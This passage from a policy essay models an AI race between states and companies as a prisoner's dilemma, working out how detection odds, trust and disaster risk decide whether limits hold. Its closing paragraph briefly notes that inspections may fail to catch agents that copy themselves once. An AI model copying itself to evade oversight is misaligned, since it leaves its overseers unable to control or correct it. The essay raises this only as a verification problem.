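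### Can rivals accept limits?

Fauchet argues that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them, and many people conclude that rivals will never accept any limits. One way to test that conclusion is a simple game in which two states each choose whether to comply with a limit or race ahead. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | B complies | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
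| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 2 each |

If B complies, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by complying. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by complying. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had complied. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the strongest version of the claim that rivals cannot accept limits.

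The result depends on cheating staying secret. Suppose that B complies but has a probability *p* of detecting A's cheating in time to start racing too, which leaves both with 2. On average, cheating then gives A:

4 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p* = 4 − 2*p*

Cheating is worth less than 3, the value of complying, once the chance of detection *p* is above one half. With a 40% chance of detection, cheating is worth 3.2, so A still gains by it. With a 60% chance it is worth 2.8, and A does better by complying. In that case, the risk of losing the agreement deters A without any further punishment.

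A also has to worry that B will cheat, but the better the inspections, the less A needs to trust B. If *q* is the probability that B complies, and A and B are equally good at detecting cheating, A does better by complying when *q* is greater than 2 × (1 − *p*). With a 75% chance of detection, A must think B more likely than not to comply. With a 90% chance, A only has to be more than 20% confident that B will comply. With a 50% chance, A would have to be certain.

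Late detection is much less useful. If a cheater kept a head start worth one point after being caught, it would get 3 points instead of 2. Cheating would then always be worth at least as much as complying, even if B were certain to find out.

The game also treats the two states as equals. A government that expected to win the race might value racing at more than 3, and would then refuse a limit however good the inspections were. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. Chan thought this confidence gave Trump more freedom to approve talks with China, which is plausible, but a country can hold talks without giving up its lead.

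Racing may also be dangerous in itself, even if only one state does it. Suppose a disaster would take 10 points from each state. If racing by either state carries a 5% chance of disaster, each state's expected loss is half a point, and at a 10% chance it is a full point. If this expected loss is *c*, cheating is worth 4 − *c* − 2*p*, and it is no longer the better choice once *p* is above (1 − *c*) / 2.

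| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Chance of detection above which cheating stops paying, if B complies | Confidence in B that A needs, at 75% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 25% | 33% |
| 10% | 0% | 25% |

At 10%, secret cheating is worth 3, the same as complying, so even a slight chance of detection makes cheating the worse choice. Above 10%, a state would not want to cheat even if it were sure of never being caught.

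The danger of disaster does less to remove the fear of being cheated. If B races, A faces that danger whether or not it complies, and complying also means losing the race. Complying can be the better choice for A only if a second racer adds to the danger. If each racer adds the same risk, A does better to stay out once that risk is above 20%.

The same reasoning applies to companies. Embedded evaluators would make cheating easier to detect, and Anthropic's delay shows that a company can accept at least a small limit before its rivals do.

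How strong the checks must be for a government to sign an agreement depends largely on how dangerous it believes the race to be. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", and a president who believes that will put *c* close to zero. He would then need inspections that are more likely than not to catch a cheat, which current methods probably cannot offer for small clusters or for agents that copy themselves once. Burnham has spoken of a tipping point, which implies a higher *c*, and a government that shares his view could reasonably accept weaker checks.
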